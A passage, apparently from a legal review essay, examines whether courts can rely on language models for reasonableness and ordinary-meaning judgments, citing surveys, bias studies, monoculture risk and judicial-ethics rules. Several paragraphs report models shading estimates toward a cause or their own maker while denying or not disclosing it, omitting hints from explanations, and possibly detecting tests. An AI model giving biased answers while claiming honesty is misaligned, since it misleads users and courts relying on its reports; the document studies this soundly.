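| Detention of an immigrant before deportation | 10 days | 90 days |
| Wait for a criminal trial | 6 weeks | 12 weeks |
| Police traffic stop | 12 minutes | 15 minutes |
| Ban on working for a competitor after leaving a job | 6 months | 12 months |
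| Share of profits a carmaker spends on extra safety features | 15% | 5% |

Patel and colleagues suggest that the models may favor governments and corporations, but they call the finding preliminary because they had not designed the questions to test for it. Some answers suggest the opposite. The models tended to set a lower price for a permit to demonstrate in a public park, and to tolerate fewer data breaches at a technology company and smaller cost overruns on a building contract.

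Five of the 25 questions directly concern what a government may do to people, and the models' answers were more favorable to the government on four of them. If each question were equally likely to go either way, at least four of the five would favor the government about 19% of the time (6/32). The gap on detention is too large to ignore, but five questions are too few to establish a general leaning.

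The human benchmark is also uncertain. In Tobia's 2018 survey, people put a reasonable wait for trial at 10 weeks, which is closer to the models' 12 than to the 6 weeks in the newer survey. Differences in how the two studies summarized their answers may explain part of the gap between the surveys.

### A leaning or a legal rule?

The models may have been reproducing the law. The U.S. Code's *Detention and removal of aliens ordered removed* gives the government 90 days to deport someone after a final removal order, and requires it to detain the person during that period. The models' median is also 90 days. Few members of the public would know the rule, and survey respondents were asked not to look anything up.

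A model could also have learned a longer figure than 90 days. In *Johnson v. Guzman Chavez*, Justice Alito (2021) wrote for the Supreme Court that the government may detain some people beyond the 90 days, but only for as long as is "reasonably necessary" to deport them, which the Court presumes to be six months. A model that associated the word "reasonable" with the case law might answer 180 days.

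The models' answers about detention also varied widely. At least half of them differed from the median by 60 days or more, so many models were not giving the 90-day figure. A mixture of answers such as 30, 90 and 180 days could reflect either recall of several legal limits or a habit of giving round numbers.

The evidence for recall is stronger on the notice a landlord must give before entering a tenant's home for repairs. Nearly all the models' answers were 24 hours. *State Laws on Landlord's Access to Rental Property*, a list the legal publisher Nolo updated in July 2025, shows that 16 states set or presume 24 hours or one day for ordinary repairs. Eight states and the District of Columbia require two days, Virginia requires 72 hours for routine maintenance, Wisconsin requires 12 hours, and 13 states have no statute. So 24 hours is the most common legal figure, but it would be wrong in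 much of the country.

Patel and colleagues criticize the models for treating a flexible standard as a fixed rule. Some legislatures have done much the same with the notice landlords must give. The California Code (2023), for example, requires "reasonable notice" and presumes that 24 hours is enough unless there is evidence to the contrary.

Other matches are looser. The Massachusetts Legislature's *Massachusetts Noncompetition Agreement Act* limits most bans on working for a competitor to 12 months, the same as the models' median. But that is one state's maximum, and a year is an obvious round number. The U.S. Department of Justice explains in *Speedy Trial Act of 1974* that federal prosecutors have 30 days from arrest to file charges and that the trial must start within 70 days after that. The models' median of 12 weeks falls between the resulting limits of 10 weeks from the charges and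 about 14 weeks from the arrest.

The models are less likely to have been recalling law when they answered 5% of profits for car safety or $50 for a demonstration permit, since neither figure matches an obvious national rule. They may have been giving familiar numbers, as GPT-3.5 did when Grimmelmann and colleagues asked it to complete a rating without any context. Their car safety figure may also be closer to what carmakers actually spend. People's idea of a reasonable amount is partly an ideal, so a model that gave more weight to common practice would produce a lower figure.

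Some independent evidence suggests that models rely heavily on legal authority. When Posner and Saran asked GPT-4o to explain its rulings in their simulated appeal, 99% of its explanations mentioned precedent and none mentioned policy, compared with 61% and 16% of the human judges' explanations.

If the models were recalling the 90-day period from the statute, their answers would not be evidence of a general preference for the government, but they would not be good evidence of lay judgment either. Congress chose the 90-day period, while the survey participants' median was 10 days. A court that asked a model what the public considers reasonable would get Congress's view, which it could already find in the statute.

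### How to tell the explanations apart

Researchers could start by asking a model for a "legally reasonable" period, then asking what period most people without legal training would consider reasonable. If it answered 90 days to the first question and about 10 to the second, the first answer probably came from the law. They could also name a state in the question, since a model that recalled landlord law should answer 12 hours for Wisconsin and two days for Alabama.

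The most informative questions would be those on which the law gives the government less power than the public would. On these questions, the models' answers should be less favorable to the government than people's if the models are reproducing the law, but still more favorable if they have a general leaning toward the government.

When no law sets a quantity, researchers could compare a model's answers to pairs of prompts that differ in only one respect. One prompt might ask how long a city agency can reasonably take to return a deposit, and the other might ask the same about a small charity. Betley, Treutlein and colleagues (2026) used this kind of comparison in *Value Leakage* to test whether models' values influence answers that should be neutral.

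Explanations from the models might help, since they could cite the statute, but they can also be misleading. Betley and colleagues found this when they asked models to estimate the number of spots on all living giraffes, and added that the user had made a bet and would donate to a good cause if the estimate fell on one side of a threshold. In one run with Claude Opus 4.6, an estimate of 40 million or less would trigger the donation to the good cause. The summary of the model's reasoning began with 54 million and worked down to 36 million, while repeatedly describing the estimates as honest. Comparing answers to paired prompts reveals such a shift even when the explanation contains a denial.

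### Which respondents the models resemble

Patel and colleagues also measured how similar the models' answers were to those of different groups of people. They treated each set of 25 answers as a list of numbers and put the questions on a common scale. A similarity of 1 means two lists have the same pattern.

| More similar group | Similarity | Less similar group | Similarity | Effect size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
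| Men | 0.702 | Women | 0.695 | 0.10 |
| Aged 45 or over | 0.706 | Aged 18–44 | 0.691 | 0.20 |
| White | 0.702 | Non-white | 0.686 | 0.22 |
| Bachelor's degree or higher | 0.706 | Less education | 0.687 | 0.25 |

The effect size is the difference between two averages divided by the typical spread within each group. Even the largest, 0.25, is small. It means that if someone drew one result at random from each education group, the more educated group's result would be closer to the models' about 57% of the time. For men and women, the figure would be about 53%.

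All four differences were highly statistically significant, but that is not very informative because the researchers simulated thousands of respondents by drawing answers at random from those of about 250 real people. A larger simulation would have made the same small differences look more significant. The non-white group contained only about 65 people of several ethnicities, so the study can't show how well models match any one ethnic group.

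People's answers differed by demographic group on only three of the 25 questions. More educated people gave higher figures for lawyers' fees, and men gave higher ones for interest rates and permit prices. All six model families were closer to the more educated group on fees, and four were closer to men on interest rates. The model families were not reliably closer to either sex on permit prices.

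Legal knowledge could also explain part of this pattern. Older and more educated people may be more likely to know the usual figures because they have rented out a home or signed a non-compete agreement. If so, the models' answers would resemble theirs partly because both reflect the legal rules. The study did not measure participants' knowledge of the law.

A small average difference could still matter in particular cases. Patel and colleagues cite scholars who argue that men and women may disagree about whether a mistake about sexual consent was reasonable, and that Black and white people may disagree about a police stop. The survey's question about the length of a traffic stop would not reveal such a disagreement.

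### How norms enter a model

A model gets some of its norms from the text it is first trained on. People who publish a lot online contribute more of that text than people who rarely write, and Newsom worried that this would leave poor and rural communities underrepresented. The text also includes statutes, court opinions and advice for landlords. A tenant who thinks 24 hours' notice is too short may never write about it, while many websites repeat the legal minimum.

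Later training influences the models' answers more directly. In *Judges Shouldn't Rely on AI for the Ordinary Meaning of Text*, Curl, Henderson and colleagues (2025) point out that a small number of academics, industry researchers and foreign data workers produce much of the material for this stage, with a growing share produced by other models. They trace ChatGPT's frequent use of "delve" to data workers in Nigeria and Kenya, where the word is more common in formal English. A preference for one word is harmless, but it suggests that a small group's habits can show up in the answers every user gets.

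The reward models that predict raters' choices during training can reflect norms other than the raters'. Elle (2025), in *Reward Model Perspectives*, found that these models matched the opinions of several demographic groups poorly and could systematically reward harmful stereotypes. Describing a target group in the prompt was not enough to correct this, which is another reason to be cautious about persona prompts.

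Developers also make deliberate choices about values. In 2022, Anthropic introduced a training method that uses a written list of principles, drawn from sources such as the UN's declaration of human rights and other AI companies' rules. Curl and colleagues object that a private company selected the principles, though most people would accept many of the ones they quote, such as discouraging torture.

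A developer can also change a model's answers after training by adding instructions that users don't see. Users discovered that xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, had instructed its Grok 3 model to ignore sources that said Musk or Donald Trump spread misinformation. The company's head of engineering said that an employee had made the change without asking and that the company had reversed it. A judge who consulted Grok before the discovery probably would not have known about the instruction.

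Finally, developers can block answers to certain questions. Curl and colleagues note that models from DeepSeek, a Chinese company, refuse to discuss the Tiananmen Square protests. They also asked OpenAI's o3-mini for examples of legislation that could inspire a law aimed at companies like OpenAI, and it refused. When they asked about Anthropic instead, it suggested a European law. The difference is some evidence of blocking, but a model's answers vary from run to run, and Curl and colleagues do not report how often they repeated the test.

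Curl and colleagues conclude that models reflect their creators' discretionary choices and not typical human language. The evidence that developers can influence answers is strong, but that doesn't mean the answers are usually far from the public's, and on most of the 25 reasonableness questions they were not. Still, a court can't tell from a single answer whether someone's choice has affected it.

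### When the developer is a party

This problem is most serious when the developer has a stake in the case. Curl and colleagues warn that a company could train a model to read statutes and contracts in ways that favor the company's owner, perhaps without anyone noticing. Their example is Elon Musk, whose companies Tesla and SpaceX are involved in many lawsuits.

Researchers have since looked for such favoritism outside the law. *Corporate Loyalty* (Finke and Casper, 2026) tested 21 models from seven companies on 206 negative news stories about those companies. The researchers asked the models to discuss each story, using 25 prompt templates, and had other models score how favorable the responses were. Their analysis accounted for differences in how damaging the stories were and how positive the models were in general.

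Models from four companies treated stories about their own maker more favorably than stories about other companies. On a five-point scale, the difference was about 0.6 points for xAI, 0.3 for DeepSeek, 0.2 for Anthropic and 0.1 for OpenAI. There was no evidence that models from Google, Meta or Alibaba did the same.

A company might have trained its models to protect its reputation, or might have caused the bias by accident, such as by training them on its employees' writing. Finke and Casper's third possibility is that a model developed the tendency without any encouragement from its developer. *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* (2025) suggests that the tendency can arise with very little encouragement. Models that were told they were "Kingo", a fictional model, strongly preferred Kingo's equally fictional maker, Ramp AI, which no developer could have trained them to favor.

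Betley and colleagues found a similar bias in some models. When users asked how likely the AI bubble was to burst and mentioned a possible investment, Claude models gave lower probabilities if the investment was in Anthropic than if it was in OpenAI. They often mentioned a conflict of interest but rarely said that it had affected the estimate. OpenAI's models showed no bias on this question, and Gemini 3.1 Pro was slightly biased against Google. Many of the effects in the study were small.

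At all four companies in Finke and Casper's study, the newest models were the least partial. Developers may be reducing this partiality, or newer models may be better at detecting tests.

None of these studies tested how a model interprets a legal text in a case involving its maker. Defending a company's reputation and reading a contract are different tasks, so the effect might be smaller in court, but even a slight bias could decide a close case. Lawyers could check for bias by replacing the company's name with an invented one and comparing the answers. This might not work in a well-known dispute, because the facts could still identify the company.

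Using a competitor's model would not guarantee neutrality. Finke and Casper measured the difference between how models treat their own maker and how they treat other companies, so the results could partly reflect harsher treatment of rivals.

### When minority views disappear

The models' answers often varied less than people's, even though the 26 models came from six companies. Patel and colleagues measured this with the median absolute deviation, the typical distance between an answer and the middle answer in its group. For the price of a permit to demonstrate, the deviation was $75 for people and zero for models, because most of the models' answers were exactly $50. For the length of a traffic stop, it was 3 minutes for people and zero for models.

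Models varied less than people on at least 13 of the 25 questions, but they varied more on at least five. For immigrant detention, the typical spread in answers was 60 days for models and 8 days for people. For the gap between a used car's odometer reading and its true mileage, the spread was 2,000 miles for models and 100 miles for people. So the claim that models turn standards into rules holds for many quantities, but not all.

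Low variation matters because the law sometimes gives weight to a minority's view. Suppose 30% of the public would consider a company's conduct unreasonable, and a jury of twelve must be unanimous. If the court picks jurors at random, the chance that at least one of them shares the minority's view is

1 − 0.7¹² = 98.6%

If 2% of a model's answers express that view, the chance that at least one of twelve simulated jurors expresses it is 1 − 0.98¹², or about 22%, so the simulated jury would usually agree from the start. In the real jury, someone would almost certainly raise the objection, and the others would have to answer it.

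Raising the temperature would make the models' answers more varied, but they would not necessarily vary the way the public's do. On immigrant detention, the models' answers already varied far more than people's and were still much too high.

### The same error in many courts

If many judges consulted the same model, its mistakes would affect all their decisions in the same way. Computer scientists call reliance on one system across a field algorithmic monoculture. *LLMs in Interpreting Legal Documents* (2025) warns that courts could fail together even if the system they shared were more accurate than any alternative.

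Suppose nine courts decide the same question independently, and each has a 70% chance of being right. The majority will be right about 90% of the time, because the courts' errors tend to cancel out. Now suppose all nine follow the same model, which is right 80% of the time. Each court is more accurate, but the majority is now right only 80% of the time, because all nine courts make the same errors.

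Kleinberg and Raghavan proved a similar result in 2021, which *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) summarizes. A shared scoring rule can look like the best choice to each decision-maker and still leave society worse off than if the decision-makers had relied on less accurate but independent judgments.

Real courts read one another's opinions, so they are not fully independent. But they still disagree, and a conflict between appeals courts can prompt the Supreme Court to take a case. This happened in *Johnson v. Guzman Chavez*, where two federal appeals courts had disagreed with three others about which detention provision applied. If all five had followed the same model, there might have been no conflict to prompt the Court's review.

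Consulting several models would help less than one might expect. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models often give the same wrong answer. In an extreme case, a Google model and one from the company Writer, with no publicly stated connection, agreed on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong. More accurate models also tended to make more similar errors, so the problem may not go away as models improve. The study used benchmark questions with known answers, so the overlap on questions of ordinary meaning could be larger or smaller.

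Hedden and Raghavan (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, reject the common objection that monoculture shuts the same people out of every opportunity. They argue that when the number of jobs is fixed, the same number of applicants will be left without one whether or not employers share an algorithm. This defense doesn't carry over well to courts, because the number of favorable judgments isn't fixed. A model that misread a standard insurance clause could cause every policyholder with that clause to lose.

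Hedden and Raghavan take the loss of independent information more seriously. They suggest that combining many different algorithms into one system could preserve that information, but doubt that this is practical. They also see an advantage in monoculture, because bias may be easier to detect and correct in one shared system than in many.

### Compared with judges, juries and dictionaries

Human judges are not a neutral alternative. *Do Judges Behave Like Algorithms?* (Manchanda, Chen and colleagues, 2026) studied more than 22,000 bail decisions by 21 magistrates in the Texas county that includes Houston. In similar cases, the same magistrate reached the same outcome 76% of the time, but two different magistrates agreed only about 55% of the time, so a defendant's freedom depended heavily on which magistrate was on duty. One pair disagreed in 94% of cases involving defendants aged 24 or younger.

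A shared model would remove much of that luck. Whether this would be an improvement depends on the norm the model applied, since a model that was too harsh on young defendants would be too harsh on all of them. Deciding bail also differs from deciding what a word means. The magistrates heard from lawyers on both sides, and some of the apparent inconsistency came from facts the court's data did not record.

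Jurors come from a wider range of people than judges do, and each jury decides only one case, so an unusual jury does limited damage. But twelve people are a small sample, and a jury usually doesn't explain its verdict. Researchers can measure a model's leanings much more precisely than a jury's, because the jury disbands after its one case.

Dictionaries also carry the norms of a small group of editors, and many courts repeat the editors' mistakes. But the editors wrote the definition without knowing about the case, and the publisher can't change a printed copy during the lawsuit. Curl and colleagues add that a dictionary only defines a word, whereas a model can also apply the definition to the facts. That makes judges more tempted to defer to the model and gives the developer's choices more influence over the result.

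Curl and colleagues also consider the comparison with law clerks, who help judges with research and drafting and have views of their own. Judges vet and employ their clerks, while an AI company controls its model and can alter it at any time.

Researchers can test models in ways that would be impossible with people, which is a clear advantage. Before any court uses a model, they can easily give it the same bail hearing a thousand times and change only the defendant's age, which nobody could do with a magistrate. The results apply only to the version tested, though, and a new hidden instruction could immediately make them out of date.

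## May a court rely on a model's answer?

Pruss and Allen (2025), in *Against AI Jurisprudence*, accept for the sake of argument that a model could predict very accurately how the public would answer a question about a legal text or a person's conduct. They do so because they think the most serious objections would remain. A court that knew what the public thinks would still need a legal reason to give that opinion weight and a fair way to bring the prediction into the case.

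### Three kinds of case

Whether lay opinion matters depends on whether the legal standard is descriptive, normative or hybrid. Arbel applies this distinction to the use of models.

An accurate prediction would be most useful in consumer deception cases. Whether an advertisement would mislead a reasonable consumer depends largely on how real consumers understand it, and judges are often badly placed to know. In a 2019 case about debt collection, the federal appeals court in Chicago conceded that federal judges are "not necessarily good proxies" for the unsophisticated consumers the statute protects. Later that year, the Ninth Circuit rejected a claim that the word "diet" in a soft drink's name misled buyers. Its reason was a claim about shoppers, that reasonable consumers do not read the word as a promise of weight loss. By contrast, a trial court hearing a dispute between two yogurt makers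 over the claim "33% less sugar" had a survey, and found it persuasive evidence that most consumers misunderstood the claim. A model's prediction would be just as relevant as the survey if it were as accurate.

Even in these cases, the percentage isn't enough to decide the outcome. The Federal Trade Commission considers an advertisement deceptive if it misleads a significant minority of reasonable consumers. If a model correctly predicted that 15% of shoppers would misread a label, someone would still have to decide whether 15% is significant and whether those shoppers were being reasonable.

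Police searches are mostly at the other extreme. The Fourth Amendment forbids unreasonable searches and seizures, and courts usually decide what is reasonable by weighing the government's need against the intrusion on the individual. In *Tennessee v. Garner* (1985), the Supreme Court weighed these and held that police may not shoot an apparently unarmed burglary suspect just to stop him from escaping. Such shootings would have been unconstitutional even if a model had correctly predicted that 80% of the public approved of them, because constitutional rights exist partly to protect people from majorities.

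However, some search cases also depend on how people react to the police. Arbel imagines a court ruling that no reasonable person would find a certain search coercive, although simulated members of the community do find it coercive. An accurate prediction of people's reactions is relevant to such a ruling. The court might still require more firmness than most people could manage, but it should then admit that it is setting a norm rather than describing the public.

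Negligence combines both kinds of question. If a model in 1932 had correctly predicted that most people saw nothing wrong with tugs that had no radios, Learned Hand could have believed the prediction and still found the owners at fault in *The T.J. Hooper*. He would have learned what people expected of tug owners, but he would still have had to decide what to require of them. He could also have used the prediction to anticipate that his ruling would surprise the industry. Arbel similarly argues that lay reactions are useful even to people who consider reasonableness purely normative, because a standard that few people understand will do little to guide their behavior.

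### Is ordinary meaning an opinion poll?

Pruss and Allen conclude that ordinary meaning is partly a value judgment, which neither a survey nor a model can discover, although it seems descriptive because textualists treat it as a fact about how readers understood a text. They point out that leading textualists have a hypothetical reader in mind. Justice Antonin Scalia and Bryan Garner defined ordinary meaning as what the words conveyed to "reasonable people" at the time, and Amy Coney Barrett, before she joined the Supreme Court, called it a construct. In *Bostock*, however, Justice Samuel Alito appealed to real people, writing that a survey of every American alive in 1964 would have found hardly any who thought the ban on sex discrimination covered sexual orientation.

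The ordinary reader is hypothetical, but evidence about real readers can still show that a claim about the ordinary reader is implausible. Similarly, engineers measure real drivers' reaction times to decide how long a yellow light should last, even though the average driver is also hypothetical.

Pruss and Allen are more convincing when they argue that no evidence can determine how much context to give the reader. Their example is *Biden v. Nebraska* (2023), in which the Supreme Court struck down a program to forgive student loans. Barrett argued in a concurrence that a reasonable reader, aware of the context, would expect Congress to speak clearly before giving an agency so much power. A model given that context might read the statute as she did, while a model given only the statute's words might not. Both could accurately predict how real readers would answer, because those answers would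 also vary with the information the readers had.

Pruss and Allen also argue that a judge who simply adopted the result of a poll, real or simulated, would not be doing the job. The Constitution gives judges the duty to decide cases, they say, and a coin toss would remove a judge's biases just as completely. But a poll, unlike a coin toss, is evidence of how readers understand a text. A judge who explains why the legal test depends on readers' understanding, and why the prediction is reliable, has given reasons for the decision. The objection is stronger against a judge who asks a model whether a parent with a stroller broke the park's rule and adopts the answer without explanation. Pruss and Allen expect judges to use models' definitions as one flawed source of evidence among others, but they would never let a model decide whether the parent broke the rule.

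### A record of lay opinion

Arbel does not want models to decide cases either. A judge who writes that "no reasonable person" could see a matter differently may be making a policy choice while appearing to describe what people think. Judges have rarely had to defend such statements, partly because checking them is expensive. Arbel cites an estimate that each survey costs the federal government $65,000. If a court had a cheap and accurate record of lay opinion, the judge could still depart from it, but readers would notice and expect a reason.

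In Arbel's imagined version of *Leonard v. PepsiCo*, the judge reports the model's 68% figure for teenagers but gives it much less weight because contract law uses an objective test. A critic could see exactly where the judge departed from the evidence. But Judge Wood's real opinion was more open about this than Arbel suggests, because she held that the number of people who took the offer seriously was irrelevant.

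The record would also depend on the judge's choices, including whom to simulate and what to ask. In the soft drink case, the judge could simulate all shoppers, people who buy diet drinks or people trying to lose weight. The Ninth Circuit wrote about a promise of weight loss, but Arbel describes the ruling as being about whether the drink would help with weight management. A shopper could easily expect help with managing weight without believing in a promise of weight loss, so an accurate model could support the court on one question and contradict it on the other.

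Finally, the judge decides how much the answer counts. The judge in Arbel's example discounts the 68% figure but doesn't say by how much, and a large enough discount would justify any result.

Prompt shopping would also distort the record. If judges publish mainly the answers that support them, their rulings will look better founded than they are. Judge Newsom wrote in *Snell* that ChatGPT's definition matched his own impression, and Grimmelmann and colleagues wonder what he would have done if it had differed. He did publish Bard's more doubtful answer about the trampoline, but nothing required him to.

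Arbel's defense is therefore strongest in consumer deception cases, where a judge who departs from accurate evidence of lay opinion should explain why. It is weaker for police searches, because a judge would have to justify departing from a poll before protecting an unpopular suspect.

### Where the discretion goes

These choices illustrate a more general argument by Pruss and Allen, who think models move judges' discretion into choices about method instead of removing it. Judges have also exercised discretion in this way with older methods. In 2022, a federal trial judge in Florida struck down the rule that required masks on public transportation. The judge found that "sanitation" could mean either making things clean or keeping them clean, and chose the first meaning partly because a corpus search suggested it was more common. That meaning excluded masks.

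Using a model involves choices, including which prompt and version to use. Pruss and Allen accept that judges would become more consistent if they all used one model and one prompt. But someone would have to choose both, and the developer's training decisions would affect every answer. Those decisions would be harder for judges and parties to see than a choice between two dictionary definitions. Gur-Arieh and colleagues use the term "normative smuggling" for an answer that presents a value judgment as fact.

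Moving discretion from the judge to an independent body can still be an improvement. If that body chose the model and the wording of the prompt before a dispute arose, nobody could choose them to help one side win. The method would still contain value judgments, but the judge would have less room to steer the result. This safeguard is missing when judges write their own prompts after reading the briefs.

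### Four reasons to trust a model

Grimmelmann and colleagues examine four reasons that supporters give for trusting models' interpretations: the training data, measurements of the models' outputs, the persuasiveness of the text and the predictability of the results. They argue that none of these yet justifies relying on a model in court.

Several of their examples come from Adam Unikowsky, an appellate lawyer who has argued before the Supreme Court. He goes further than Newsom or Arbel and has used Claude to decide entire cases from the briefs. He thinks using AI to find the ordinary meaning of words should be about as controversial as using GPS to find directions, because the best models were trained on nearly the entire internet.

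Grimmelmann and colleagues reply that reading the same text aloud to a tortoise wouldn't make it an authority on English. They add that the design of GPS gives engineers good reason to expect accurate positions, while models' training doesn't guarantee accurate answers about meaning. The tortoise comparison is slightly unfair, since models have learned a great deal from their training text. But only tests can show whether they learned how ordinary readers understand a legal text, and the models that Purushothama and colleagues tested matched readers' judgments moderately at best.

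Grimmelmann and colleagues accept that, in principle, a court would have good reason to trust a method's next answer if the method had accurately answered many similar questions. But that record would validate only the method tested. Evidence that a model's written answers match people's answers, for example, would not show that its token probabilities do.

A test of a model's accuracy also needs a standard independent of the model. Arbel and Hoffman want to predict what the parties to a contract would have said, and suggest that a model can supply the best available guess. Even if it can, a court would need other evidence to check whether that guess is accurate.

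Unikowsky did use an outside standard, the Supreme Court's decisions, and Claude reached the same result in 27 of 37 cases, or 73%. But a program that always answered "reverse" would do about as well, because the Court reverses the lower court in roughly 70% of the cases it decides. Unikowsky also wrote that in the other ten cases he was often more persuaded by Claude than by the Court. He may be right that Claude's answers were better, but then agreement with the Court is a poor measure of quality, and readers have to rely on his judgment of which opinion was better.

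### Persuasive opinions

A well-argued opinion used to be good evidence that its author had thought about the case. Grimmelmann and colleagues argue that persuasive text no longer shows that any legal reasoning took place, since language models can write a convincing opinion for either side on request.

They also argue that a decision's authority depends on how the court reached it. Michigan's highest court sanctioned a judge for flipping a coin to decide which parent would have a child at Christmas, and an eloquent opinion would not have excused him. Mathematics is different, because a correct proof is still correct even if the idea came in a dream.

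Unikowsky's experiments are the best evidence for the other side. In 2025, he gave Claude Opus 4 the briefs and main precedents from *Williams v. Reed*, a case he had recently argued, and asked it the questions the justices had put to him. He concluded that "a robot lawyer would be an above-average Supreme Court advocate." *An AI Playground for the Courts* (Ho and Martin, 2026) reports that many of the answers sounded plausible, although Claude sometimes missed the point of a question. His posts impressed Justice Elena Kagan. *Claude wins high praise from a Supreme Court justice*, which draws on a Bloomberg Law report, quotes her as saying that Claude "did an exceptional job" with a difficult Confrontation Clause dispute that had twice divided the Court. The clause gives criminal defendants the right to confront the witnesses against them.

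Supporters can also point out that nobody can observe a judge's thinking. A judge may decide by instinct and find the reasons afterwards, and readers still evaluate the opinion by its arguments. It seems inconsistent to reject an equally good argument because a model wrote it.

One reply is that people trust judges for more than what they write. Judges take an oath, must withdraw from cases in which they have a personal interest, and can lose their jobs for misconduct. Another is that a model's stated reasons may not be the ones that produced its answer. Grimmelmann and colleagues cite a 2025 study in which models often used hints in a question without mentioning them in their explanations. Judges can also give misleading reasons, but they are responsible for the opinions they sign.

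Each side has a point about a different kind of answer. A judge can check Claude's argument about the Confrontation Clause against the precedents, but can't check a claim about common usage that way. Unikowsky's results therefore support Waldon and colleagues' recommendation to use models as partners in argument much more than they support using models to report lay opinion. Grimmelmann and colleagues also approve of asking models for counterarguments, as long as nobody assumes that the better-written argument is right.

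### Predictable answers

Unikowsky hopes that one AI system could decide cases more consistently than thousands of individual judges. To preserve some diversity, he suggests that courts could add a "random ideological factor" to its outputs. Grimmelmann and colleagues think he misunderstands the value of diversity, which comes from judges approaching a case in different ways rather than from random variation in who wins.

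They add that predictability alone doesn't make a method legitimate and can't replace accuracy. A rule that the party with the longer name always wins would be easy to apply and perfectly predictable, but nobody would defend it. If a model is also accurate, predictability is an advantage, because people can learn their legal position before they sign a contract or start a lawsuit.

They get that advantage only if their question produces the same answer as the court's question. Grimmelmann and colleagues asked a version of GPT-3.5 Newsom's two questions about landscaping 1,000 times, then repeated the test with more casual wording.

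| Opening question | Trampoline counts as landscaping | Does not count | Unclear |
|---|---|---|---|
| What is the ordinary meaning of "landscaping"? | 12.4% | 7.8% | 79.8% |
| whats landscaping mean? | 6.6% | 42.4% | 51.0% |

A homeowner who asked the casual question was about six times as likely to get "no" as "yes", while a judge who asked the formal one was more likely to get "yes". Newer models may be less sensitive to style, but chatbots are partly designed to adapt to how their users write. This helps in conversation but is a disadvantage when two people need the same answer.

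### A question asked in chambers

Newsom published his queries in *Snell* after the court had decided the case, so neither Snell nor his insurer could suggest another wording, try another model or show that ChatGPT's definition resembled Wikipedia's. Grimmelmann and colleagues compare a judge who consults a model on their own to one who recruits an expert witness without the usual checks. In a federal trial, the judge must make sure that an expert's methods are reliable, and the other side can cross-examine the expert. Grimmelmann and colleagues don't have the same objection when a party offers a model's output as evidence, because the opponent can then challenge it.

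Judges already look up words in dictionaries without asking the parties. Grimmelmann and colleagues acknowledge that this is odd, since it is partly an investigation of facts outside the normal process. But a dictionary entry exists before the case begins, so lawyers can find it, quote it in their briefs and explain why another definition is better. A model's answer does not exist until the judge writes a question, so lawyers can't respond to it in advance. Corpus searches raise the same difficulty, which is why Chief Justice Durrant objected to Lee's search in *Rasabout*.

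Scher argues that consulting a model could violate judicial ethics rules. The code of conduct for federal judges prohibits ex parte communications but doesn't define the term. In its narrow sense, the term means contacts by or for one side in the other side's absence, such as a private call between a judge and a prosecutor. In a broader sense, it includes a judge's contacts with any outsider about a pending case.

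Scher thinks a chatbot probably counts under the broader definition. Its answers are personalized, the exchange resembles a conversation, and the chatbot is neither court staff nor a disinterested legal expert, both of whom judges may consult. Good intentions would not be a defense. In 1992, West Virginia's highest court rejected that excuse from a judge who had phoned the president of a medical center to speed up a case about an injured infant's insurance payment.

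The ex parte argument is weaker than it first appears, because the cases Scher discusses involve judges who contacted people, and no person answers a chatbot query. Search engines also personalize their results, yet few people would call a web search an ex parte communication. A dictionary is easier to distinguish from a chatbot, because it gives every reader the same text and does not respond to the judge.

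Even so, the main reason for the rule applies to chatbots, because a model's answer can influence the judge without the parties having a chance to respond. The code's exception for legal experts lets a judge obtain written advice if the parties can object and respond. Following the same procedure with a model would address most of the concern, whether or not the query counted as a communication.

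A rule in the American Bar Association's model code for judges fits the problem better. It forbids judges to investigate the facts of a case independently, including online. They may consider only the evidence and any facts that qualify for judicial notice, which a court may accept without proof.

Under Rule 201 of the Federal Rules of Evidence, a court may take judicial notice of a fact only if nobody can reasonably dispute it, either because it is generally known in the court's area or because it is easy to confirm in a source whose accuracy nobody can reasonably question. For example, a court can use a calendar to confirm which day of the week an accident happened. A model's prediction that 60% of shoppers would misread a label doesn't qualify, because the other side can reasonably question both the model and the prompt. Years of successful tests might change that for some kinds of question.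 The parties would still be entitled to be heard, and in a civil case the jury would have to accept the noticed fact as true, so a mistake could do serious harm.

Rule 201 covers only the facts of the particular dispute, not the general facts that courts use to interpret the law, and the meaning of a statute is a legal question for the judge. This is a large part of why judges can freely consult dictionaries, and it probably permits them to ask a model what a statutory term means. It does not let them ask a model whether Ross's dog was in danger or whether a trucking company was careless, because the parties must prove those facts.

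### When a judge says that no reasonable person could disagree

Judges deciding summary judgment aren't supposed to weigh the evidence, only to determine whether there is a real dispute for a jury to resolve. When the dispute is about how people would understand an advertisement, the ruling depends on a claim that all reasonable people would understand it the same way.

An accurate model could show that a judge is wrong about how ordinary people would understand something. If 68% of teenagers would have taken the Pepsi commercial as an offer, Judge Wood could still have called them unreasonable, but she could not plausibly have described her ruling as a fact about viewers. Arbel cites Kahan and colleagues, who studied a similar ruling in which the Supreme Court relied on a video of a police car chase. They argued that the justices in the majority probably hadn't realized how much their own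 cultural and ideological commitments had influenced what they saw.

The prediction is much less useful for keeping a case from a jury. If a model correctly predicted that 75% of people would see the commercial as a joke, a judge who dismissed the case for that reason would be weighing the evidence and siding with the majority. A reasonable jury might agree with the other 25%. Even near-unanimous answers from a model would be weak support for dismissal, because models' answers often vary less than people's. So a judge has better grounds for using a model to doubt that a question is one-sided than to conclude that it is.

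Grimmelmann and colleagues point out that a jury's verdict is a yes or no without reasons, which any machine could produce. People accept the verdict because twelve citizens heard the evidence and argued about it. A model does neither, even if it predicts most verdicts correctly. A judge can use a dictionary to interpret a statute without raising this problem, because juries don't decide what statutes mean. But a judge who used a dictionary to rule on what viewers understood from a commercial would displace the jury, just as a judge who used a model would.

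If the case goes to trial, a party might want to show the prediction to the jurors. In a negligence case, jurors have little need for it, because the law relies on their own sense of reasonable care. Courts also generally exclude testimony that merely tells jurors what verdict to reach, and a prediction that 77% of people would find the defendant negligent is very close to that. The prediction would be more helpful in a deception case about an advertisement for children, because the jurors are all adults.

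## What tests and rules would make a model's answer usable as evidence?

Courts already accept evidence of public opinion. In trademark and false advertising disputes, each side can hire an expert to survey consumers, and the other side can challenge the results. Grimmelmann and colleagues use these surveys to show what evidence from language models would need before courts could rely on it.

### How trademark surveys gained acceptance

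One trademark dispute concerned "Fish-Fri", the name of a coating mix for fried fish. The question was whether consumers took the name to mean one company's product or any such mix, so consumers' answers were direct evidence. At first, American courts often rejected surveys as hearsay because the respondents were not in court to be cross-examined. Surveys are now routine, and Grimmelmann and colleagues cite a count of more than 1,000 trademark surveys in cases reported between 1991 and 2012.

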